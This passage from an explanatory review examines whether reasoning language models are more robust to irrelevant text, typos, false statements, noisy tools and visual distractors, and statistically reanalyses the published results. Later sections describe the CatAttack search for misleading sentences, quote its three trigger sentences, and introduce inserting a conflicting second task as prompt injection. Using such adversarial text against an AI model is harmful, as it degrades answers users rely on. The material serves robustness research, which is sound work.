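Akimitsu compares only absolute losses. The other three measures, calculated here from the accuracies in the table above, give different impressions of the same experiment.

| Type of model | Relative loss | Ratio of error rates | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17% | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Can reason, but did not | 23% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
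| No reasoning mode | 31% | 1.25 | 0.60 |

The models that reason by default look considerably more robust when measured by relative loss, since they lost about one correct answer in six while the models with no reasoning mode lost almost one in three. They look slightly less robust when measured by the ratio of error rates, because their errors rose by 34%, compared with 25% for the models with no reasoning mode. They look modestly more robust when measured by the change in log-odds.

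Akimitsu's confidence interval gives a rough idea of which of these differences could be chance. If the models with no reasoning mode had lost the same 17% of their correct answers as the reasoning models, their accuracy would have fallen by 7.6 points, 3.8 points less than the reasoning models' did. The interval ends at 3.5 points less, so equal relative losses fall just outside it. An equal change in log-odds would have meant a loss of 11.3 points, almost exactly what the reasoning models lost, so there is no detectable difference in log-odds, just as there is none in absolute loss. Equal error ratios would have meant a loss of about 19 points, which is also inside the interval. This check treats the reasoning models' loss and both groups' clean accuracy as known exactly, so the result for relative loss is only suggestive.

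"No protection" therefore fairly describes the absolute losses, but not the relative ones. But the smaller relative loss doesn't show that reasoning models are better at ignoring irrelevant text. Anything that raises clean accuracy without changing the absolute loss, including more training data or a larger model, would also reduce the relative loss.

A typical reasoning model is still the better choice for noisy input. The models that reason by default got 55.1% of the problems right with the irrelevant passage added, more than the 44.3% that the models with no reasoning mode got right without it.

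### How the wrong answers differ

Akimitsu also measured whether each model gave the same answer on all five runs. The score is 1 if the answer never changes and falls by 0.2 with each change. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered the score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Since both groups were less accurate with the passage, Akimitsu concludes that models with no reasoning mode tend to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models' answers vary between runs.

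If this is right, running a reasoning model several times is more likely to reveal an error, and a majority vote might recover some correct answers. But the effect is very small. A fall of 0.015 means about one extra change of answer in every thirteen sets of five runs. The score also combines correct and incorrect answers, so the repetition of wrong answers is inferred from two averages.

The explanations suggest that the errors arose mostly in the reasoning itself. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the passage reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning by 12 points and the share with correct final answers by 13. The answer followed from the written reasoning nearly as often with the passage (84.6% of the time) as without it (85.9%), so a reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the steps would usually miss the problem. Asking for an explanation raised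 accuracy by about 6 points overall, but it didn't detectably reduce the loss from the passage.

Evidence from models that read images is similar. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that reasoning-tuned models generally mention irrelevant visual cues more often than the models they were built from, and that these mentions are more common in their wrong answers. More frequent mentions alone aren't a sign of weakness, because a model may mention a cue in order to dismiss it. The link with wrong answers is more worrying, and the paper describes cases in which the model treated an irrelevant cue as evidence for its answer.

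Irrelevant text doesn't always make a model reason for longer. In Akimitsu's experiment, the passage had no detectable effect on how many reasoning tokens models used. But in NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer and were less accurate when the distractors resembled the question more closely.

### A short deduction among irrelevant rules

Economics problems are difficult even without noise, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed because it was distracted. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) used a task that is easy without noise. The model is told that A is true and given four rules that form a chain, such as "If A then B" and "If B then C". It then has to say whether the last item in the chain is true. The actual items have random meaningless names. They mixed in between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules about other items, doubling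 the number each time, and ran 20 differently worded trials at each level.

One study tested nine reasoning models and seven instruction-tuned models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The reasoning models could write thousands of tokens per answer, while the others were limited to 128. Most models were tested only until their accuracy fell below 95%.

| Outcome with up to 128 irrelevant rules | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
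|---|---|---|
| Accuracy never below 95% | gpt-oss 20B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B (QAT), Phi-4-reasoning-plus (tested in two set-ups) | Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 12B, Mistral 7B |
| Accuracy fell below 95% | DeepSeek-R1 14B (65% at 64 rules), R1-Distill-Llama-8B (80% at 128), Gemma 4 E2B (80% at 128), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (at 128) | Llama 3.1 8B (90% at 32 rules), Phi-4-mini (80% at 128), Granite 3.3 8B (at 128) |

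Neither group did clearly better. Five of the nine reasoning entries stayed at or above 95%, as did four of the seven instruction-tuned models. Several models in each group had perfect scores at 128 rules, including gpt-oss 20B, Qwen3.5 9B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, had the largest drop.

With 20 trials per level, most of the differences between individual models could be chance. A model that gets all 20 right might still have a true accuracy of only 84%, and the difference between 20 and 16 correct answers isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11 by Fisher's exact test). A model could also easily miss the 95% threshold by chance. If it had a 97% chance of being right on every trial, regardless of the number of rules, it would still have about a 64% chance of falling below 95% on at least one of the eight levels. DeepSeek-R1 14B's result is harder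 to attribute to chance, because 13 correct answers out of 20 is significantly worse than 20 out of 20 (p = 0.008), though this p-value overstates the significance because the result was picked as the worst of sixteen. Also, one of its seven failures was a response from which the grading program couldn't extract an answer.

A more serious problem is that the correct answer was "True" in every trial with irrelevant rules, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "True", without finding the relevant rules. When Islam and colleagues instead added a rule that contradicted the chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as correct, the instruction-tuned models scored 0% or close to it, and usually still answered "True". The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. They were evidently more likely to give another answer, which could have lowered their scores when there was no contradiction.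 Some of the instruction-tuned models' apparent resistance to distraction may therefore come from a tendency to answer "True". A fairer test would include chains with a missing link.

All three DeepSeek models in the test are smaller models distilled from R1, and all three fell below 95%. In their first medical study, Vishwanath and colleagues also found that distilled reasoning training made models less accurate on clean questions and more vulnerable to distraction. The increase in vulnerability was clear for sentences about other people's health (p = 0.003) but only borderline for medical terms used in a non-medical sense (p = 0.06). Distillation may therefore affect robustness differently from reinforcement learning, and comparisons that group all reasoning models together cannot detect this difference.

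## What happens when the underlying model is held fixed?

The comparisons so far set reasoning models against general-purpose models that also differ in developer, size and age. Studies that hold the underlying model fixed remove those differences, but their results still disagree. Extended reasoning made typing errors more harmful to GPT-5.4 and false statements more harmful to two small open models, yet faulty tools harmed GLM-4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less when they reasoned. In a study of models that read images, irrelevant details reduced accuracy more in all six reasoning-tuned versions than in the models they were tuned from.

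### Two designs that answer different questions

Researchers can measure the effect of extra computation at answer time by switching a hybrid model's thinking on and off. To measure the effect of reasoning training, they can compare a base model with a version trained further for reasoning. That version usually writes longer answers too, so unless the researchers match the lengths, a difference in robustness could come from either the changed weights or the longer answers.

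Turning thinking off doesn't remove all reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B with thinking on solved 63% of the problems in AIME24, a mathematics competition, and wrote 11,394 tokens on average. With thinking off, it solved 24% and still wrote 4,062 tokens, far more than a bare answer needs. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that hybrid models with thinking off write longer answers than an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and that these answers still contain words that signal reflection.

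Stricter prompts only partly suppress reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), models told to write only the answer produced less visible reasoning, but on open-ended tasks they still wrote a good deal of it, and their accuracy fell by about 15 points. An on–off comparison therefore compares more reasoning with less, so it probably understates whatever effect reasoning has.

### Typing errors and GPT-5.4

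*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* compares GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high". The researchers took 100 questions from each of four tests and corrupted one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or by swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde"). With keyboard slips, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. The table shows the points lost on each test.

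| Test | Keyboard slips, thinking off | Keyboard slips, thinking on | Swapped letters, thinking off | Swapped letters, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 6 | 23 | −3 (a gain) | 8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

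Clean accuracy was almost the same with thinking on or off, so all four measures show that thinking increased the damage on average. Thinking also lowered accuracy on the corrupted questions. In the economics and GSM-NoOp comparisons, by contrast, the reasoning models were generally still more accurate on noisy input, even when the noise lowered their accuracy a lot.

However, the average depends heavily on HellaSwag, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference between the modes under keyboard slips. Without HellaSwag, the average losses are 10.3 points with thinking off and 12.0 with thinking on. On PIQA, the thinking mode lost less to both kinds of error. The overall difference of about 5.5 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the four sets of answers are independent. The true standard error is probably smaller, since the two modes presumably answered the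 same questions, but chance could still account for a good part of the difference.

Losses in this study also vary a lot between experiments. With one word in ten corrupted by keyboard slips, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points on GSM8K in the main experiment, 5 in a second and 38 in a third. The samples and prompts differed, but such a wide range for one model on one test makes a gap of 5.5 points harder to interpret.

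Writing out steps doesn't always make a model more robust to typos. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same four tests, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a chain-of-thought prompt. On average across the published scores, keyboard slips lowered accuracy by 5.3 points with either prompt, while swapped letters lowered it by 2.8 points with direct answers and 5.3 points with chain of thought. The second comparison makes direct answers look more robust than they are, because GPT-4o solved only 42% of the clean GSM8K problems that way, which left less room for its score to fall. On the corrupted questions, chain of thought averaged 82% with both kinds of error, while direct answers averaged 72% with keyboard slips and 75% with swapped letters.

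### How a typing error does its damage

The researchers trace the damage to the tokens that a misspelled word splits into, which the model has seldom seen together. The model's attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. The misspelled word's tokens often get more weight than their number would suggest, which leaves less for the rest of the question. The model also gets the wrong information from them, because they don't carry the meaning of the original word.

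In one GSM8K problem, keyboard typos lengthened the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens, and the resulting word fragments received 67% of the attention. The correct answer was 14, but the model answered 4, a number it had copied from the problem.

Filler words such as "um" and "you know" lengthen a prompt without breaking up its words. They changed the accuracy of the four open models in the main experiment by less than 2 points on every test. By contrast, typing errors at the same rate lowered the GSM8K accuracy of one of those models, Qwen3.5-9B, by 14 points for keyboard slips and 28 points for swapped letters. The researchers did not test GPT-5.4 with filler words.

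Comparing prompts of equal length gives less convincing evidence that fragmenting words lowers accuracy. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with neutral padding and 64.2% with keyboard slips that made the prompt equally long, a difference that could easily be chance. It scored 68.2% with swapped letters, which fragmented the words just as much as the keyboard slips. A regression on 4,160 corrupted questions that the models had answered correctly before corruption gives better evidence. The more fragmented the question, the more likely the models were to get it wrong, and the link grew stronger after the researchers adjusted for length.

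They also tried to repair the damage inside the model. For each corrupted GSM8K problem, they replaced the attention pattern, the token content, or both with those from a clean run. Clean attention alone made three of the four models significantly worse, presumably because the model then attended to the right positions but retrieved the wrong content. Clean content alone significantly improved accuracy only in Llama. Restoring both recovered 45–71% of the lost accuracy in three models, but not in Qwen3.5-9B.

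The effect of a typing error depends heavily on where it falls. The researchers used GSM-IC problems to compare errors in the relevant part of a question with errors in the added irrelevant sentence. Errors in the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, while those in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5, which was not significantly different from zero. In ordinary GSM8K problems, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when swapped characters affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of these swaps change the correct answer, for example by turning 48 into 84, so they aren't really noise. This inflates the GSM8K losses, probably in both of GPT-5.4's modes.

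The researchers measured attention in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had no access to GPT-5.4's internal workings and could only score its answers. More importantly, the mechanism explains why typing errors do harm, but not why they do more harm when thinking is on. The researchers suggest that a long trace carries an early misreading forward, but they did not test this directly.

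One result counts against this suggestion. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment that corrupted the models' chains of thought instead of their questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B withstood this much better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and randomly inserting the word "not" hardly affected it. The comparison doesn't hold the underlying model exactly fixed, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Still, the result suggests that reasoning models can recover from mistakes in their own reasoning. Misreading a corrupted question may be harder to recover from, because the model has no clean copy to check it against.

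### Irrelevant and false statements in science questions

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger on–off test, with 6,828 multiple-choice science questions and two small hybrid models. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short statements that were helpful, irrelevant or false. For example, one question asks which figure of speech a text uses, and the correct answer is paradox. An irrelevant statement defines hyperbole, and a false one defines paradox as an exaggeration for effect. The table gives accuracy for some of the conditions.

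| Added text | Qwen3-8B, thinking off (%) | Qwen3-8B, thinking on (%) | Hunyuan-7B, thinking off (%) | Hunyuan-7B, thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| One irrelevant statement | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| One false statement | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two false statements | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

Irrelevant statements did little harm in either mode. Qwen3-8B lost 1.5 points with thinking on and 0.8 with it off, a difference within the margin of error. Hunyuan-7B lost half a point with thinking on and gained 3 points with it off. The gain suggests that some of the "irrelevant" statements were useful, perhaps because a definition of a related term helps a model rule out an option. For this reason, NoisyBench filtered out added text that might help.

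False statements did far more harm, especially with thinking on. A single false statement lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16 points with thinking on and 10 with it off. Thinking mode had more correct answers to lose, which could explain part of the difference. But if it had lost the same share of them as non-thinking mode, it would have scored 84.9% instead of 79.9%. For both models, thinking mode lost more on all four measures. It was still slightly more accurate than non-thinking mode, except when Hunyuan-7B received two false statements.

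Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking reinforces errors when the input contains misinformation. The losses are consistent with this, but a false definition is a harder case than an irrelevant one, because there is some reason to rely on background material that comes with a question. Helpful context also reduces the harm. When one helpful statement was placed next to the false one, Qwen3-8B's loss in thinking mode fell from 16 points to 3.

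The effect of thinking on how easily sources sway a model may depend on the model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how far differently presented sources sway a model's judgement. Thinking made Claude Haiku 4.5 less easily swayed at every level of presentation, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 slightly more responsive to sources with a plausible methodology. No model got better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones in either mode.

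### Faulty tools and difficult users

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools, so noise can come from its tools as well as its user. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists both kinds, based on logs of real interactions. Its user noise consists of ambiguous or contradictory instructions, redundant information, changes of topic, and requests that test the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise consists of failed calls and outputs that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with useless material.

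A language model writes the noise, following a prompt that the researchers tuned to lower the performance of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. They then used the same prompt for all models. The resulting noise is closer to adversarial padding than to everyday accidents. Tuning the prompt against a reasoning model could have put reasoning models at a disadvantage, but o3 lost a smaller share of its successes to tool noise in simulated customer service than any other model in the study.

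The benchmark covers 24 models and three kinds of task. τ²-bench simulates customer service, VitaBench simulates everyday services such as deliveries, and the search tasks require combining facts from several documents to answer a question. Noise reduced scores by 20.8% on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking models are less robust than non-thinking models in most scenarios. After reading the traces, they report that reasoning models often mistake noise for an important signal and build a plausible argument around it. They suspect that training on carefully cleaned data causes this.

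The main results table in Wang and colleagues' paper mostly goes against their conclusion. In four of the five combinations of task and noise, the thinking models lost a smaller share of their score than the non-thinking models, as calculated here from the published results. With tool noise on τ²-bench, for example, the thinking models lost 31% of their successes on average and the non-thinking models 38%. The exception was search, where the thinking models lost 22% and the non-thinking models 18%. Wang and colleagues base their conclusion on scores for individual scenarios, such as airline bookings, which may weight the results differently.

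Neither set of averages is a fair test, because the two groups contain different models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 appear only in the non-thinking group, and GPT-5.2 and o3 only in the thinking group. Eight models appear in both, and comparing each one with thinking off and on removes most of this problem. The table gives their losses, again calculated from the published scores, with thinking off first.

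| Model | τ²-bench, tool noise: points lost (off / on) | τ²-bench, tool noise: relative loss (off / on) | Search, tool noise: relative loss (off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 26 / 19 | 35% / 25% | 17% / 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 / 16 | 32% / 22% | 15% / 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 / 23 | 37% / 33% | 21% / 21% |
| GLM-4.5 | 20 / 21 | 32% / 30% | 18% / 18% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 20 / 23 | 39% / 37% | 23% / 22% |
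| Qwen3-Max | 23 / 31 | 40% / 36% | 23% / 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 / 23 | 37% / 38% | 19% / 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 / 27 | 45% / 47% | 29% / 19% |
| Average | 22.9 / 22.9 | 37% / 33% | 21% / 21% |

On search, the thinking group's disadvantage almost disappears in the paired comparison. It came largely from two non-thinking models with no partner in the thinking group, DeepSeek-V3-0324, which scored slightly higher with noise, and GPT-4.1, which lost only 7%. On τ²-bench, pairing cuts the advantage of thinking from 7 percentage points to 4 because it leaves out two non-thinking models that lost almost half of their successes (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1) and two thinking models that lost a quarter or less (GPT-5.2 and o3).

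The remaining advantage on τ²-bench depends on the measure. Six of the eight models lost a smaller share of their successes with thinking on, but only three lost fewer points, and the average loss in points is the same in both modes. GLM-4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the clearest benefit, because thinking reduced their losses on all four measures. Each lost 7 fewer points with thinking on, with standard errors of about 3 and 2 points, respectively, based on the variation between runs. The two Gemini models did slightly worse on all four measures with thinking on, but the differences are well within the margin of error.

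Several models lost a smaller share with thinking on one task and a larger share on the other. GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max lost a smaller share with thinking on τ²-bench and a larger share on search. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. The direction also changed between tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its two modes differed by only one point on search.

Some of these pairs are also doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores never differ by more than one point between the modes, so the switch may have done very little. Qwen3-Max's clean score on τ²-bench rises from 57% to 87%, and the two Doubao entries have separate names, so each of these pairs may be two differently trained models rather than one model in two modes.

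The samples are also small. Wang and colleagues used a quarter of τ²-bench, and the clean scores for its airline tasks are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 12 tasks with four runs each. The variation between runs doesn't capture the uncertainty from having so few tasks. The table is therefore good evidence against the claim that thinking generally makes agents less robust, but only weak evidence that it makes them more robust.

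### Reasoning-tuned siblings that read images

The most thorough sibling comparison uses models that read images. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, the researchers collected 800 questions with pictures and designed 100 distractors by hand. They then used GPT-5.5 to propose more in the same style and an image generator to draw them into the remaining pictures. Human reviewers checked every result and kept 506 in which the added detail was true and irrelevant and did not change the answer.

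Many of these distractors are hard negatives, because the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for details that would support a particular wrong answer. One puzzle asks what number the butterfly stands for in the equation 2005 − 205 = 1300 + [butterfly]. The answer is 500. The distractor is a red circle around 205 with the note "= 200 + 5", which is correct but useless, and might lead a model to answer 205.

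Qwen2.5-VL-7B served as the base model for five reasoning-tuned siblings from different research groups, and Qwen3-VL-8B has one sibling, its own "Thinking" version.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | With distractor (%) | Points lost | Wrong answers that mention the distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 33.8 |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 44.0 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 35.2 |
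| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 39.3 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 | 32.6 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 | 67.7 |

The distractor harmed each of the six reasoning-tuned models more than its base model on all four measures. Only MMR1 was more accurate than its base model with the distractor present.

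In a control experiment, the researchers degraded the original versions of the same 506 pictures with effects such as blur and fog. The reasoning-tuned siblings then kept more of their clean accuracy than the base models, by 1.3 percentage points on average, whereas with distractors they kept 5.0 points less. So reasoning tuning had made these models worse at handling pictures in which an extra piece of information competed with the relevant ones, rather than fragile in general.

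The evidence is still weaker than six out of six suggests. The five Qwen2.5 siblings share one base model, so if that model happened to do well on the distracted pictures, all five comparisons would shift together. The siblings lost between 1.8 and 6.5 points more than the base, and with 506 questions the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also differ from the base in ways other than their ability to reason. R1-OneVision is 8 points less accurate than the base on clean pictures, so its extra training evidently did some damage unrelated to the distractions.

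Mentions of the distractor don't fully explain the losses. Wrong answers mentioned it more often than correct ones, but the siblings that mentioned it most often weren't the ones that lost the most. MMR1 mentioned it in 31% of all its answers, compared with 19% for the base model, and had the smallest loss of the five. Vision-R1 mentioned it exactly as often as the base and lost almost twice as many points, perhaps because a model can use a detail without mentioning it. The Qwen3 pair fits the researchers' account better, since the Thinking version mentioned the distractor in 68% of its wrong answers and 32% of its correct ones.

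### Sibling comparisons on text

Few comparable tests have been done on text. One is the medical study in which distilled reasoning training made models more vulnerable to distraction, and its findings are consistent with the image results.

*Reasoning Vectors* (2025) seems at first to disagree. It added a set of weight changes that represents reasoning training to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The modified model kept a lead of 2–6% over the original on three altered versions of GSM8K, with irrelevant numbers, typing errors and stray punctuation. But whether it is more robust depends on how large its lead was on clean problems, and all the results come from a single run.

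The text-based comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of training is reported inconsistently. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-2-7B immediately before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with unrelated tasks inserted into the prompts. Without the inserted tasks, both versions answered about 49% of general-knowledge questions correctly. With an arithmetic task inserted, one version fell to 9.7% and the other to 0.7%. According to the paper's text, reinforcement learning made the model less robust, but the table's column labels give the higher score to the version trained with it. The published results therefore don't establish which version was more robust.

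## Can text chosen to mislead defeat reasoning models?

Text chosen to mislead can defeat reasoning models, but the best-known attack, CatAttack, is weaker than its publicity suggests. One of its three reusable sentences left DeepSeek-R1's error rate unchanged, and the other two raised it from 1.5% to between 2.5% and 3%. Inserting a second task with an instruction to carry it out is far more damaging. It cut R1's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 89% to below 1%, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 9 to 14 points on the same test.

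### How CatAttack found its sentences

Reusable misleading text predates today's large language models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes short sequences of words that mislead a system when added to any input. The researchers found some of these sequences using a deliberately simple reading-comprehension model, and they also worked, to varying degrees, on more advanced models with different designs.

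Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, applied a similar method to reasoning models. Searching for misleading text by testing each attempt on a reasoning model is slow and expensive, because the model writes a long trace every time. They therefore searched against DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model from the same family as R1, and then tested R1 on the text they found.

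In each round of the search, GPT-4o proposed text to put before or after a mathematics problem and checked that the problem still meant the same. V3 answered the new version, and a third model compared its answer with the known solution. If V3 was right, GPT-4o was shown the earlier failures and tried again, up to 20 times per problem. Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong without any added text. The search found text that made V3 fail on 574 of the remaining 1,618 problems (35%), and R1 also got about 114 of those 574 altered problems (20%) wrong.

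Both percentages probably overstate the effect of the added text. V3 had up to 20 chances to fail each problem, so a 2.1% chance of error per attempt would produce a 35% failure rate even if the text had no effect. Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the cases that R1 had apparently failed. Only 60% still posed the original problem, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 of the 574 problems, or 10%. R1 might have failed some of these without any added text, but the paper doesn't report how many.

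From the successful attacks, the researchers picked three sentences that could follow any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They then tested these on 225 problems drawn from nine collections, running each version six times.

Unlike the other two texts, the suggestion of 175 could reasonably be taken as a hint. R1 took it as one in a published example that asks for the length of a triangle's side. R1 correctly answered 61 without the added sentence, but when the sentence was included, it ran into a contradiction in its working and settled on 175, reasoning that the problem suggested a number around there.

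### What the 300% figure measures

The paper's abstract reports that the sentences make a wrong answer more than 300% more likely. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeated the figure as "300 percent more errors". The figure comes from R1's combined error rate of 4.5%, against a baseline of 1.5%. The error rate tripled, which is an increase of 200%, not 300%.

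A more serious flaw is that the combined rate counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. This gives a model more chances to fail, as the strictest scores on GSM-IC do. The last row of the table shows this report's calculation of the rate to expect from three attempts at the baseline error rate, assuming the attempts fail independently.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
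|---|---|---|
| Baseline error rate | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Errors with the saving advice | 1.7 × baseline | 1.94 × baseline |
| Errors with the cat fact | 1.0 × baseline | 1.24 × baseline |
| Errors with the suggested number | 2.0 × baseline | 1.24 × baseline |
| Failed with at least one of the three | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Expected from three attempts if the text had no effect | 4.4% | 8.2% |

If errors were independent, three harmless sentences could have produced almost exactly the combined figure for both models. Real errors are not independent, so three clean attempts would probably have produced fewer failures, and the sentences may have had some effect. But without a run of three clean attempts scored by the same rule, the combined figure is not evidence of one.

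The calculation depends on how Rajeev and colleagues computed the baseline, which they describe only as a random success rate "calculated over 10 runs per query". If 1.5% is the average error rate per run, the table is right. If it is the share of problems that R1 failed at least once in ten runs, the error rate per run could be as low as 0.15%. At that rate, three clean attempts would give about 0.45%, and the attack would have raised errors tenfold.

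The published numbers favour the first reading. The distilled model's error rates for the separate collections are all multiples of 0.5% and add up to 8.0%, so they appear to count whole problems, 16 out of about 200. Its baseline would then be about 5.7 problems, which could be an average over several runs but not a count of problems that failed at least once.

The results for single sentences are better evidence, because they compare one attempt with one attempt. The suggested number doubled R1's errors, and the saving advice raised them by 70%. The cat fact had no effect on R1 but raised the distilled model's errors by about a quarter, yet the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

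The suggested number doubled R1's error rate but lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 98.5% to 97.0%. The irrelevant passages in Akimitsu's economics problems lowered reasoning models' accuracy by about 11 points. Measured in log-odds, however, R1's drop was larger, at 0.71 compared with 0.48 for the economics problems. The suggested number therefore had a considerable effect for a model with such high accuracy, but it added only one or two errors per hundred problems.

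Chance is also hard to rule out. In a single run through 225 problems, a doubling of errors means about seven instead of three or four. Six runs make the estimate more precise, but not as precise as six times as many problems would, because a few difficult problems can account for most of the errors. The paper's largest increases, up to tenfold, are for individual collections of about 25 problems each.

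### The later version of CatAttack

Rajeev and colleagues presented a later version with a larger test at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, they added the sentences to 1,000 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and some models became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly. General-purpose models such as Mistral and Phi-4 were also affected, so the weakness is not specific to reasoning models. SafetyNews also lists DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 among the models tested.

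An increase of 700% means eight times as many errors. If each of three sentences is tried once and the underlying error rate stays the same, chance failures can at most triple the errors counted, so they cannot explain the worst case. They could explain it only if each sentence was run several times and a single failure in any run was enough to count. The settings in Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, the code released with the paper, call for six runs per sentence. The code also defines success as the ratio of error rates, so a rise from 0.5% to 4% gets the same score as one from 10% to 80%.

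All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on a newer model comes from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, which found that filler words barely affected Qwen3.5-9B. But those words were not chosen for the harm they did, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a search could find text that misleads that model.

### Why the attack cannot rank V3 and R1

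R1 failed only 20% of the altered problems that V3 had failed, but this comparison probably exaggerates R1's advantage. The researchers kept only the 574 problems that V3 failed, so its failure rate was 100% by construction, and V3 would probably do better on a second try. Suppose V3 had failed half of them by chance and would fail those again only 2% of the time, but would always fail the rest. An exact copy of V3 would then fail 51% of the problems and look twice as robust as the original.

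The selection could also make R1 look more robust than it is. GPT-4o revised its text in response to V3's mistakes, not R1's, and a search against R1 might find sentences that mislead R1 but not V3. The 20% therefore measures how many of V3's failures carry over to R1, and R1's worst-case failure rate could be much higher.

To rank the two models fairly, researchers would have to search for attacks on each with the same number of attempts, test the successful ones on new problems, and compare the results with repeated clean runs. *MSCR* (2025) comes closer to this, testing twelve models with an attack that replaces words in mathematics problems. On GSM8K, every model lost more than 20 points except R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fell from 94% to 55%. Reasoning training may have helped the distilled model, but its size may explain some or all of the advantage,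 since larger models in the same family also generally lost less.

### Longer answers as a separate cost

An attack can cost users money even when the final answer is right, because they usually pay for every token in the reasoning trace. Rajeev and colleagues compared the length of each response with and without an added sentence. The table shows how many responses exceeded a given multiple of the original length.

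| Model | Over 1.5 times as long | Over twice as long | Over four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

These figures also lack a clean comparison. The length of a reasoning model's trace varies between runs on the same problem, so some second responses will be much longer than the first by chance. If lengths typically vary by about a third between runs (a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale), 17% of repeats would be more than 1.5 times as long and 5% more than twice as long, which is close to the result for o3-mini. Hardly any would be four times as long under this assumption, so either the sentences had some effect or lengths occasionally vary much more than this.

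The distilled model's figures are harder to attribute to chance, since almost a third of its responses more than doubled in length. But distilled models' response lengths may vary more from run to run. Running the clean problems twice and counting the responses that doubled would settle this with little compute.

### Inserting a second task

Zhang and colleagues tested a more aggressive kind of text than CatAttack's sentences, which don't tell the model to do anything. They inserted an unrelated task into the user's prompt, along with an instruction that conflicted with the original task. This is a form of prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in material that a model is supposed to process. The inserted tasks were simple arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and matching brackets.

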